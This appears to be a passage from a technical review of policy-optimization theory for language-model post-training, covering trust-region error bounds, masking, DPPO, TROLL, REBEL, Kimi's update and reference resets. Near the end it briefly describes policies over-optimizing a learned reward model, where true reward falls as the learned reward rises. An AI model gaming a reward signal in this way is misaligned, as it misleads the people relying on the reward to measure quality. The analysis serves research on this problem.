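| All tokens so far | That choice and the text before it | 1.001 at the first token, 60 at token 4,096 |
| Whole response | Everything | 60 at every token |

GSPO's length-adjusted ratio does not fit in this table because taking the T-th root stabilizes the ratio, but it is then no longer an exact importance-sampling correction.

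*Clip Your Sequences Fairly* (2025) argues that token ratios are wrong when all tokens share one reward, and it recommends the whole-response ratio, with clipping to control the variance. But the error comes from the objective, not the shared reward. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026) shows that token ratios give unbiased gradients of the surrogate, while the whole-response ratio gives unbiased gradients of the true expected reward. Clipping or capping the whole-response ratio brings back some bias. Li and Liu consider a capped ratio a good compromise, but it has no improvement theorem.

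### Tighter bounds

Li and colleagues kept the token ratios and tightened the error bound. The classical proof adds up the total variation distances at each token. In their example, this bounds the distance between the two policies' distributions over the first 4,095 tokens by 29, although a total variation distance can't exceed 1. Adding up KL divergences instead and applying Pinsker's inequality once at the end gives a bound of 0.45. The error bound then grows as T^1.5 rather than T².

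A third version uses the divergence between the distributions over whole responses. In the table, δ is the largest KL divergence at any token and D is the largest total variation distance at any token, while K and V are the KL divergence and total variation distance over whole responses. Li and colleagues set δ = 0.0001, D = 0.005, K = 0.01 and V = 0.05. The last column shows how small δ would have to be for the bound to fall below 1, the largest possible reward. Its values in the last two rows rest on the assumption that the other distances shrink along with δ.

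| Growth with length | Bound on the error | Value for 4,096 tokens | Largest δ for a bound below 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| T² | T(T − 1)δ | 1,677 | 0.00000006 |
| T^1.5 | (4/3)T^1.5 δ | 35.0 | 0.0000029 |
| T, using KL | 2T√(δK) | 8.2 | 0.000012 |
| T, using total variation | 4TDV | 4.1 | 0.000024 |

Li and colleagues call their guarantees the first "non-vacuous" ones for long responses. But even the tightest bound in their example guarantees improvement only if the surrogate's predicted gain exceeds 4.1, which is more than four times the maximum reward.

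If V is 0.05, as the example assumes, the expected reward cannot change by more than 0.05. An accurate surrogate could therefore predict a gain of at most 0.05, and the error bound is 82 times that. In general, the error bound 4TDV is smaller than V only if D is below 1/(4T), which is 0.00006 for 4,096 tokens.

Growth in proportion to T also requires K or V to stay fixed as responses get longer, so the average divergence per token has to shrink. If the average stays the same, K grows in proportion to T and the third bound also grows as T^1.5.

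Qi and colleagues have a second bound too, which avoids the factor T² by using an average distance. Let D̄ be the total variation distance summed over the tokens of a response and averaged over responses. Then

J(π_new) − J(π_old) ≥ S − 4ξD̄

They call this bound tighter for long responses and closer to what PPO and their own algorithm control. However, it can never guarantee an improvement. The average of |w_t − 1| is twice the total variation distance at each token, so S is at most 2ξD̄, and the right-hand side is at most −2ξD̄. The bound also limits losses no better than an elementary one does, because the expected reward of any policy at that distance can fall by at most 2ξD̄, whatever the surrogate's value.

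### Does masking restore the guarantee?

All the bounds of Li and colleagues depend on the largest divergence at any token, so they propose Trust Region Masking to control it. This method stores the rollout policy's probabilities, computes the exact KL divergence at every token of a response, and drops the whole response from the update if the divergence at any token exceeds a threshold.

They reject the simpler option of dropping only the offending tokens. They argue that removing terms from the loss doesn't change the rollout policy or the new policy, so the theorem's premise is still false. The same objection applies to dropping whole responses, which also leaves both policies unchanged.

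Li and colleagues largely concede this later in the paper. If the divergence is below the threshold in every reachable state, the mask removes nothing. Otherwise, the error bound does not apply, and even a low rejection rate does not mean that the masked surrogate is close to the full one. They conclude that masking is instead useful for keeping a few responses with extreme ratios from dominating the gradient, and for checking whether the bound's premise is plausible, based on the share of accepted responses. They recommend keeping that share above 70%.

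The acceptance rate is a poor test of divergence in rare states. Li and colleagues construct a state where the divergence is 1 nat but which the policy reaches with arbitrarily small probability. If one response in a million reached that state, a batch of a few hundred would almost certainly miss it. The acceptance rate also falls as responses get longer. If each token independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of exceeding the threshold, the mask keeps 66% of responses with 4,096 tokens and 19% of those with 16,384. To avoid this bias against long responses, Li and colleagues offer variants that average over the response, but these have weaker guarantees.

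They also state a guarantee that doesn't need the premise:

J(π_new) − J(π_old) ≥ S_kept − B − r − V

S_kept is the surrogate gain from the accepted responses, B bounds its error, r is the share of rejected responses, and V is again the total variation distance over whole responses. This guarantee can never be positive either. S_kept − B is at most the true change in reward from accepted responses, which is at most V, so the right-hand side is at most −r.

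The proof shows a stronger result than the theorem states: rejected responses can lower the expected reward by at most r, so the term V is unnecessary. Without V, the bound can be positive for small enough updates. But if the mask limits each token's ratio, B grows exponentially with the length of the response. For 4,096 tokens, B is about 0.1 if every ratio is within 0.01% of 1, and about 55 if every ratio is within 0.1% of 1.

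The experiments used much looser thresholds. Li and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics problems, with separate software for generation and training. Training was stable when they limited the KL divergence to 0.05 nats at any token, or to 0.001 nats on average. When they loosened these limits to 0.1 and 0.002, neither limit alone kept training stable, but using both did. With the 0.05-nat limit, their T^1.5 bound for 4,096 tokens is about 2,600. The results are evidence that dropping badly mismatched responses stabilizes training, but the theorem does not explain why these thresholds work.

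### DPPO: limiting the probability that moves

Qi and colleagues keep PPO's structure but change the test for when a token stops contributing. Their algorithm, Divergence Proximal Policy Optimization (DPPO), removes a token's gradient if the update would move its probability further from the rollout policy and the distance between the two next-token distributions already exceeds a threshold. Computing that distance over the whole vocabulary takes too much memory, so the simplest version uses only the sampled token:

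|π_new(y_t|s_t) − π_old(y_t|s_t)|

In their stability tests, Qi and colleagues used a threshold of 0.15, which reverses PPO's treatment of the two changes from the previous section. It blocks further movement after the fall from 0.99 to 0.80 but allows it after the rise from 0.0001 to 0.01. Most of their larger runs used a threshold of 0.2, which allows further movement after either change.

The simplified distance is never larger than the true one, and it can miss changes among tokens other than the sampled one. It is zero if the sampled token keeps its probability while two others swap theirs. A second version tracks the 20 most likely tokens, which covered between 99.4% and 99.9% of the probability in one training run. The two versions performed about equally well.

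The stability tests used a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 1,460 mathematics problems that it could already solve at least some of the time. A stable algorithm should therefore reach 100% accuracy on them. The researchers chose the less precise number format BF16 to expose numerical problems. They got these results:

- Without any step limit, the gap between the training and generation probabilities grew until performance collapsed, even at a learning rate of about one in a million. CISPO's capped ratios did not prevent a collapse either. DPPO came close to 100%.
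- The limit has to be centered on the probabilities from the software that generated the responses. When Qi and colleagues centered DPPO on recalculated probabilities from the training software instead, it collapsed too. Skipping the recalculation also saves about 25% of the training cost.
- A small share of updates did most of the damage. In responses with a negative advantage, at most 0.5% of updates lowered a token's probability by more than 0.5. Blocking only these was enough to stabilize training, but blocking only those above 0.8 was not.

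The last result is particularly convincing because the researchers removed only the suspected cause. It also fits the theory's emphasis on the largest divergence. But for responses of 8,000 tokens, the T² bound can be positive only if D is below 0.000125, whereas a limit of 0.5 was enough in practice.

Another experiment, on a 1.7-billion-parameter model, removed clipping only for tokens with a probability below 0.1, which made learning much faster. Many of the tokens that clipping had held back were numbers, mathematical symbols or words such as "Wait" and "Since", which often start a new step in the reasoning. Removing both the upper and lower limits worked best. Removing only the upper limit, a stronger form of DAPO's change, helped little, while removing only the lower limit sped up learning at first, but performance later fell as responses lost variety.

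In five larger setups, with Qwen models of 8 and 30 billion parameters, DPPO learned faster than GRPO with DAPO's clipping interval and ended with higher scores on competition problems. It also raised its score from a learned reward model faster, to 70.3 after 450 steps compared with 45.2 for GRPO. A higher reward does not by itself show better responses, since models from after step 150 did worse in an outside comparison despite their higher reward. Qi and colleagues therefore used step 150 for that comparison, in which DPPO's win rate was 80.9% and GRPO's was 77.1%.

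### TROLL: projecting back into the trust region

DPPO and PPO both switch off the gradient of a token that has moved too far. TROLL, the method of Becker and colleagues, replaces the next-token distribution with the closest one inside the trust region. If the network's current distribution is p, the projection is the distribution q that minimizes KL(q‖p) subject to KL(q‖π_old) ≤ ε. The solution is a weighted geometric average of the two policies:

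q(a) ∝ π_old(a)^(λ/(1+λ)) × p(a)^(1/(1+λ))

A one-dimensional search finds the weight λ for each token. If p is already inside the trust region, λ is zero and nothing changes.

In the background section's three-action example, suppose the old policy is (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), the network has moved to (0.171, 0.760, 0.069), and the limit is 0.122 nats. The projection uses λ = 1 and returns (0.330, 0.538, 0.132), the same distribution that a mirror step of size 1 gives.

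The idea comes from robot learning. In 2021, Fabian Otto and colleagues developed such projections for Gaussian policies, which choose continuous actions such as joint movements. They enforced the limit separately in each state. Otto also coauthored the TROLL paper, as did Gerhard Neumann, who coauthored the 2013 survey of policy search for robots. Language models need a version for discrete tokens. Qwen3's vocabulary has 151,936 tokens, but TROLL keeps at most 64 per position. On average, 5 to 10 tokens cover 99.999% of the probability.

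The training objective uses the ratio q/π_old, and gradients pass through the projection, so a token at the limit can still affect the update. The network's own output, p, may still be well outside the trust region, so Becker and colleagues add a penalty on KL(p‖q) that pulls the network toward its projection. The limit holds exactly for the distributions in the objective, but only approximately for the model that generates the next batch of responses. The mathematical results cover the projection and the effect of dropping unlikely tokens, but do not include an improvement bound.

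Becker and colleagues report typical gains of 3 to 10 percentage points in mathematics and 7 to 18 in programming. The table shows final success rates for Qwen3-8B on held-out questions from the training collection and on other mathematics tests. REINFORCE++ is another method without a value function.

| Training method | Held-out, clipping | Held-out, TROLL | Other tests, clipping | Other tests, TROLL |
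|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 64.0% | 69.1% | 54.1% | 55.1% |
| Dr. GRPO | 65.3% | 67.4% | 54.9% | 54.6% |
| PPO | 60.2% | 71.5% | 50.8% | 59.1% |
| REINFORCE++ | 62.6% | 72.8% | 52.0% | 57.8% |
| GSPO | 0.0% | 70.6% | 0.0% | 58.0% |

The gains are large for PPO and REINFORCE++ but small for GRPO and Dr. GRPO on the other tests. GSPO with clipping failed completely, so its row shows that TROLL prevented a collapse but doesn't measure how much TROLL would add to a working run. TROLL projected about as many tokens as clipping affected, which suggests that the benefit comes from how TROLL limits tokens rather than how many it limits. No model had more than 14 billion parameters, and none used expert routing, which can cause large mismatches between training and generation.

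### GPPO and other divergences

Cai and colleagues generalized the distance to any f-divergence in their framework, GPPO. An f-divergence is the average of f(w) over the old policy's actions, where f is a convex function with f(1) = 0. Total variation, KL and chi-squared divergence are examples. Cai and colleagues prove that the squared total variation distance is at most a constant times any suitable f-divergence, and they substitute this inequality into the 2015 bound.

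The resulting theorem still contains the factor 1/(1 − γ)², so it gives no guarantee for their own training runs, which give one undiscounted reward to a whole response. *Learning Perturbation Robust Policies for LLM Agents with Stable Optimization* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) also builds on the discounted bound. When the distance is total variation, the penalty in the GPPO theorem is proportional to the distance instead of the distance squared. The largest possible surrogate gain is also proportional to the distance, so shrinking the update doesn't help, and the bound can be positive only if γ is below one third.

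The framework is more useful for comparing algorithms, each of which combines a divergence with a way of estimating it from the sampled token. PPO applies total variation to the ratio alone, and DPPO applies it to the change in probability. Cai and colleagues tested twelve combinations on an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model. On four mathematics competitions, standard GRPO averaged 27.7%, DAPO's clipping interval 34.6%, DPPO 39.0% and the best new combination 41.5%. On programming problems, the same methods scored 52.4%, 54.3%, 53.8% and 59.7%.

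The best combination multiplies the log ratio by the token's old probability before comparing it with the limit. If the limit of 0.22 applies in both directions, a token can rise from a probability of 0.1 to about 0.9 before the limit takes effect. This change gives a total variation distance of at least 0.8 in a single state, far outside any trust region for which a theorem guarantees improvement. The combination's success supports the finding of Qi and colleagues that ordinary clipping restrains unlikely tokens too much, but it doesn't support the idea that training works because the new policy stays close to the old one in every state.

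## 2025 and 2026: mirror descent and reference resets in post-training

The bounds that depend on response length come from treating each token as a decision. If the whole response is treated as one decision, the single-state result from the background section applies, and an exact mirror step of any size raises the expected reward. Several recent algorithms for post-training, the stage after a model has learned to predict text, target this step directly. A theory from November 2026 concerns how quickly a series of such steps can turn a capable model into a nearly optimal one.

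### The normalizing constant

For a prompt x and a response y, the exact update is again exponential reweighting:

π_new(y|x) = π_old(y|x) exp(η r(x, y)) / Z(x)

The obstacle is the normalizing constant Z(x), which sums over all possible responses. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ responses of 1,000 tokens, so no program can compute it. Taking logarithms gives

(1/η) ln( π_new(y|x) / π_old(y|x) ) = r(x, y) − (1/η) ln Z(x)

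If Z(x) were known, a program could sample responses from the old policy and fit the left-hand side to the right-hand side by least squares.

Gao, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *REBEL*, eliminated the constant by comparing two responses to the same prompt. Let ℓ(y) be the log ratio ln( π(y|x) / π_old(y|x) ). REBEL minimizes the average of

( (1/η) ( ℓ(y) − ℓ(y′) ) − ( r(x, y) − r(x, y′) ) )²

DPO relies on the same cancellation, but it measures log ratios from a fixed reference and learns only from which response people preferred. REBEL measures them from the latest policy and uses the size of the reward difference. In the background section's three-action example with η = 1, the log ratios of the second and first actions are 0.584 and −0.416, which differ by 1, as the two actions' rewards do.

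Solving REBEL's regression exactly gives a mirror descent step. Taking a single step of Gauss–Newton, a standard method for least-squares problems, gives the natural policy gradient. REBEL uses ordinary gradient steps, so it needs no Fisher matrix.

Gao and colleagues also proved that after T rounds, the best policy so far trails any comparison policy by at most a constant times (√(1/T) + √(Cε)). The term ε is the average squared error of the regression, and C is the largest ratio of a response's probability under the comparison policy to its probability under the distribution that supplies y′. They credit C to Kakade and Langford. In most of their language experiments, y′ came from the current policy, so C depended on how training changed that policy, which the theorem does not address.

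GPT-4 preferred Reddit summaries from a 2.8-billion-parameter model trained with REBEL to human-written ones 70.2% of the time, compared with 67.4% for PPO and 53.7% for DPO. REBEL also ended slightly further from the starting model than PPO, at 29.0 nats against 27.2. With 6.9 billion parameters, the win rates for REBEL, PPO and RLOO were within half a percentage point of one another, so REBEL's clearest advantage over PPO is that it needs no value function.

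### Kimi's replacement

The Chinese company Moonshot AI trained its Kimi k1.5 and Kimi K2 models with a simpler method. It replaces (1/η) ln Z(x) with the mean reward r̄(x) of responses from the old policy, and minimizes the average of

( (1/η) ℓ(y) − ( r(x, y) − r̄(x) ) )²

The value of (1/η) ln Z is close to the old policy's mean reward when η is small, but far from it when η is large. For example, if correct responses earn a reward of 1, others earn 0, and the old policy is right 5% of the time, then at η = 20 the mean reward is 0.05 while (1/η) ln Z is 0.85.

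Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Approximation of Log-Partition Function in Policy Mirror Descent Induces Implicit Regularization*, worked out what the method optimizes after this replacement. With unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible policy, its solution maximizes

average reward − (1/η) KL(π‖π_old) − (λη/2) χ²(π‖π_old)

The requirement that the new probabilities add up to 1 determines λ, so λ adapts to the rewards of each prompt. The extra term is the same kind of penalty that χPO adds on purpose, but here it is centered on the latest policy.

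For rewards of 0 and 1 and a success rate p, the weight of the χ² penalty approaches p(1 − p)/2 as η grows, while the weight of the KL penalty shrinks to zero. Although this weight is small when p is small, the divergence it multiplies is then large. Moving all probability to the correct responses gives a χ² divergence of (1 − p)/p, so the penalty for that move is (1 − p)²/2, or 0.45 at a success rate of 5% and 0.125 at 50%. The method is therefore most cautious about prompts that the model rarely solves. At η = 20, solving the equations gives these success rates after one ideal update:

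| Success rate before | After the exact mirror step | After Kimi's update |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | Above 99.9999% | 38% |
| 5% | Above 99.9999% | 74% |
| 50% | Above 99.9999% | 99.998% |

Real updates move much less, because they consist of a few gradient steps.

Caution is useful here because estimates of Z are unstable. Suppose the program estimates Z for one wrong response from 15 others to the same prompt. The estimate of ln Z is 0 if all 15 are wrong and 17.3 if one is right. That one right response makes the target probability of the wrong response about 30 million times lower than its old probability, instead of leaving it unchanged. With the mean reward, it lowers the target only to about a quarter of the old probability.

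Xu and colleagues trained Qwen models on mathematics problems and tested them on the 2024 and 2025 AIME competitions. They took 16 gradient steps on each batch of responses, except in the third row.

| Method | 7 billion parameters | 30 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 13.8% | 32.2% |
| GSPO | 13.8% | 44.0% |
| Policy gradient, one step per batch | 18.5% | – |
| Kimi's method | 17.6% to 19.6% | 42.6% to 44.0% |

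The ranges cover different values of η. On the smaller model, the middle value did worst, so differences of two points could be noise. The lead over GRPO was much larger than two points, but GSPO did equally well on the larger model. Kimi's method reached about the same accuracy as collecting new responses for every gradient step, and did so roughly 4.5 times as fast. The version that estimates Z from samples was very unstable and could collapse even with a much heavier KL penalty.

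### Coverage can collapse while the reward rises

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, studied whole series of updates. Sham Kakade, who coauthored conservative policy iteration, is one of the researchers, and three of the others had worked on χPO. Their measure of a model's quality is its response coverage,

C_π = average over prompts of 1 / π(optimal responses | x)

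Response coverage is the average number of samples the policy needs to produce one optimal response, so lower is better. If a model solves half of the prompts 50% of the time and the other half 1% of the time, its response coverage is (2 + 100)/2 = 51. A single prompt that it can never solve makes the number infinite.

A model with good coverage needs few samples to produce an optimal response. If each response has a one in six chance of being optimal, 26 samples will include at least one optimal response with a probability above 99%. Huang and colleagues wanted training to be similarly efficient. They call an algorithm coverage-preserving if the number of samples and gradient steps it needs grows at most polynomially with the starting model's coverage, the complexity of the policy class and 1/ε, where ε is the permitted gap to the best possible reward.

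REINFORCE fails this test. The counterexample has one prompt and a separate parameter for each response:

| Response | Reward | Initial probability |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 1 | 1/6 |
| Nearly optimal | 1 − 3ε | 1/3 |
| About 1/ε worthless ones | 0 | 1/2 in total |

The gradient for each parameter is the response's probability times its advantage. The nearly optimal response starts out twice as likely as the optimal one, so its parameter grows faster. Each worthless response is so rare that its parameter barely moves. They lose probability mainly because the nearly optimal response gains it, and normalization eventually lowers the probability of the optimal response as well. The expected reward rises throughout this phase, because a reward of 1 − 3ε is far better than 0. But the coverage grows from 6 to roughly e^(1/(4√ε)). After that, the optimal response is too rare to contribute much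 to the gradient, and training stalls.

This is coverage collapse. Sampling noise cannot explain it, since the gradients are exact, and neither can interference between responses, since they share no parameters. At a learning rate of 0.2, the highest the theorem allows, the proof gives these minimum numbers of gradient steps for reaching a gap of ε and staying there:

| ε | With a fixed reference penalty | Without a penalty |
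|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 | 17 |
| 0.001 | 681 | 4 × 10²⁵ |
| 0.0001 | 57 billion | 10²⁷⁰ |

The growth is exponential in 1/√ε, but the theorem gives almost no information about a gap of 0.01. The stalled policy is also nearly as good as the best one in this example, since always choosing the second response is only 3ε worse. The theorem therefore concerns the last small part of the possible improvement.

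Huang and colleagues simulated the effect with a larger loss. They lowered the second response's reward to 0.8 and the optimal response's initial probability to 1/16, and included 100 worthless responses. They chose these settings to make the collapse easy to see. With a fixed reference penalty, training went through a long plateau and first reached a reward of 0.99 at step 7,364. The simulation is the paper's only experiment, and it involves no language model.

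### Why a fixed reference does not help

A penalty for leaving the starting model can fail to protect the optimal response, because the penalty also changes the optimum and so has to be weak if the final policy is to be nearly optimal. In the counterexample, the penalized optimum is within ε of the best reward only if the penalty weight 1/η is at most 3ε/ln 4, which is about 0.002 for ε = 0.001. Putting all probability on the nearly optimal response gives a KL divergence of ln 3, or about 1.1 nats, so the penalty at this weight is only about 0.002 in units of reward. It starts to pull the policy back noticeably only after coverage has collapsed.

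A strong penalty keeps the policy near the starting model, where the optimal response is still common, but allows little improvement.

### Resetting the reference

A reference reset replaces the reference model with the latest policy, so that a strong penalty can protect coverage without fixing the destination. Huang and colleagues call the general scheme approximate policy mirror descent. Each stage has two parts:

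1. Make the latest policy π_t the new reference.
2. Train the policy to approximately maximize the average reward minus (1/η) KL(π‖π_t).

If every stage reaches its optimum exactly, then after t stages

π_t(y|x) ∝ π_base(y|x) exp(tη r(x, y))

where π_base is the starting model. A fixed penalty with weight 1/(tη) has exactly the same optimum. Resets therefore don't change where the policy can end up, only the route, and along this route the probability of optimal responses never falls.

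The remaining gap after t exact stages is at most ln C_base / (ηt), where C_base is the starting model's coverage. Earlier bounds for mirror descent from a uniform policy over n actions had ln n in place of ln C_base. With responses of 1,000 tokens, ln n is about 11,500, while ln C_base is 6.9 for a model that needs 1,000 attempts per optimal response.

Real training reaches each optimum only approximately. The main theorem allows for this if, at every one of T stages, the KL divergence from the new policy to the exact update is at most

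1 / ( 64 C_base T² ln(eT) )

The final gap is then at most ln(2C_base)/(ηT). For most prompts, the policy at every stage also gives an optimal response at least half as often as the starting model did. With C_base = 6, η = 1 and a target gap of 0.01, the theorem requires 249 stages, each accurate to about 6 × 10⁻⁹ nats. The coverage guarantee then holds for at least 80% of prompts.

Huang and colleagues show that an algorithm can meet this demand when the policy is softmax linear and the reward is linear in the same features. In a softmax linear policy, the log probabilities of responses are linear in fixed features, up to normalization. This resembles fine-tuning only the last layer of a network. Under these assumptions, a version of PPO with resets but no clipping takes about C_base B³/ε³ gradient steps, ignoring constants and logarithms, where B limits the size of the rewards and features.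 This is possible because the strong penalty keeps the ratios between the policy, its reference and the stage's target below fixed limits, so the gradient cannot vanish while the policy is still far from the target.

For the counterexample at ε = 0.0001, this formula gives about 2 × 10¹³ steps. That is more than the 57 billion steps a fixed reference requires under the other theorem, so the two theorems prove an advantage for resets only at even smaller gaps. In the simulation, the advantage appears much earlier. With a reset every 100 steps and a penalty weight 30 times as large, training reached a reward of 0.99 after 2,911 steps instead of 7,364. With a reset every ten steps, it took 520 steps.

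REBEL needs about as many steps as the PPO version when both of its responses come from the current policy. This closes the gap in the 2024 theorem because the current policy maintains the coverage that Gao and colleagues had to assume. Kimi's method also qualifies, since its log ratios start from the latest policy. Its number of steps grows as 1/ε^3.5 instead of 1/ε³ because using the mean reward biases the solution, and keeping that bias small requires a stronger penalty. Online versions of DPO draw new responses from the current policy but keep the starting model as the reference, so they have the same optimum as a fixed penalty and remain prone to collapse.

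### What clipping contributes

For softmax linear policies, the KL penalty already limits the importance ratios, so clipping adds nothing. Other policies may produce very large ratios, and a few samples could then dominate the estimated objective. Clipping caps their influence, so the number of samples needed depends on the clipping interval instead of the largest ratio. Huang and colleagues proved this for any finite set of policies that contains the exact updates, assuming some procedure nearly maximizes the clipped objective at each stage. They do not provide such a procedure, and they leave open whether clipping without a KL penalty can preserve coverage.

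If rewards lie between −R and R, their clipping interval runs from e^(−2ηR) to e^(2ηR), the narrowest interval certain to contain the ratios of the exact update. With their choice of η = 1/R, it runs from 0.14 to 7.4. PPO's usual interval of 0.8 to 1.2 would correspond to a penalty about ten times as strong, but their ratios are for whole responses, so the comparison does not carry over to PPO's token ratios.

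### Advice and current practice

Huang and colleagues recommend treating each stage as a local problem and solving it reasonably well before moving the reference. Many training runs instead take only one to four gradient steps per batch and either omit the KL penalty or leave the reference fixed. The theory also implies that developers should tune the clipping interval, number of gradient steps, batch size and penalty weight together. By making more progress on each batch, a run with resets may need fewer rounds of text generation, which is often the slowest part of training.

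Some developers were already resetting the reference. ProRL, a 2025 recipe for long training runs on reasoning problems, does so periodically because its developers found that the penalty toward a fixed reference could come to dominate the loss and slow the policy's updates. DeepSeek-R1 also used resets. These recipes resemble the theory more in structure than in the strength of the penalty. For rewards of at most 1, the clipped version in the theory uses a penalty weight of 1, while DeepSeek-R1 used 0.001. Their success is therefore weak evidence for the proposed mechanism. Nobody has yet measured whether coverage collapse occurs in large language models or whether resets prevent it.

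The theory also treats each response as a single decision. Huang and colleagues list three open problems: the very large importance ratios of long responses, the linear policies, and tasks with many rounds of interaction.

### Coverage in 2002 and now

Response coverage has the same role as the mismatch coefficient in conservative policy iteration. If the comparison policy is the starting model restricted to its optimal responses, the largest ratio between its probabilities and the starting model's for a prompt x is 1/π_base(optimal responses | x). Response coverage is the average of this ratio over prompts. The 2002 coefficient is instead the largest ratio over states, and it is based on state visits rather than whole responses. Both are infinite if the data source never produces something that every optimal policy needs.

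Kakade and Langford assumed that the program could start episodes from a chosen restart distribution. This is hard to arrange on a robot, but a language model can start from any partial text given as input.

Chang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Reset Policy Optimization for RLHF*, built an algorithm on this. It picks a response from a stored data set, cuts it off at a random token and lets the current policy write the rest. A learned reward model scores the result, a KL penalty discourages departures from the starting model, and PPO updates the policy. (The "reset" in the title refers to the text, and the reference stays fixed.)

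Restarts can greatly reduce the number of samples needed. If a response needs 100 correct tokens and the model gets each right with a probability of 0.95, it succeeds about once in 169 attempts. Starting from a correct first half, it succeeds about once in 13. The stored responses must contain useful beginnings, so Chang and colleagues proved that the trained policy can match the true reward of any policy that the data cover. Their proof uses natural gradient updates. Their experiments used PPO updates instead, and GPT-4 judged the resulting summaries better than those from ordinary PPO and DPO.

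### Resets with a learned reward

Huang and colleagues assume that the reward is given and bounded. If it comes from a learned model, preserving coverage means preserving the responses that this model ranks highest, which may not be the best ones. Resets also weaken the reference penalty's protection against errors in the learned reward, because t exact stages keep the policy only as close to the starting model as a fixed penalty with weight 1/(tη) would.

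In the earlier three-action example with a faulty reward model, one mirror step lowered the true reward slightly, to 0.292, where it would stay with a fixed reference. If the reference moves after every stage, the true reward falls to 0.163, then 0.069, and continues toward zero while the learned reward rises.

Gao and colleagues saw a possible sign of this when they trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model for three rounds of REBEL against a learned reward model. Its score on Arena Hard, a test with difficult user requests, fell from 34.5 after the first round to 30.4 after the second and 30.0 after the third, although its score on another chat benchmark improved slightly. They suspected overfitting to the training prompts, but over-optimization of the reward model would look similar, and the experiment can't distinguish between them.

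Resetting the reference without collecting new judgments lets the policy move further from the data used to train the reward model. DeepSeekMath handled this problem by resetting the reference when it retrained the reward model. New judgments of the latest policy's responses can correct the old reward model's errors on such responses.
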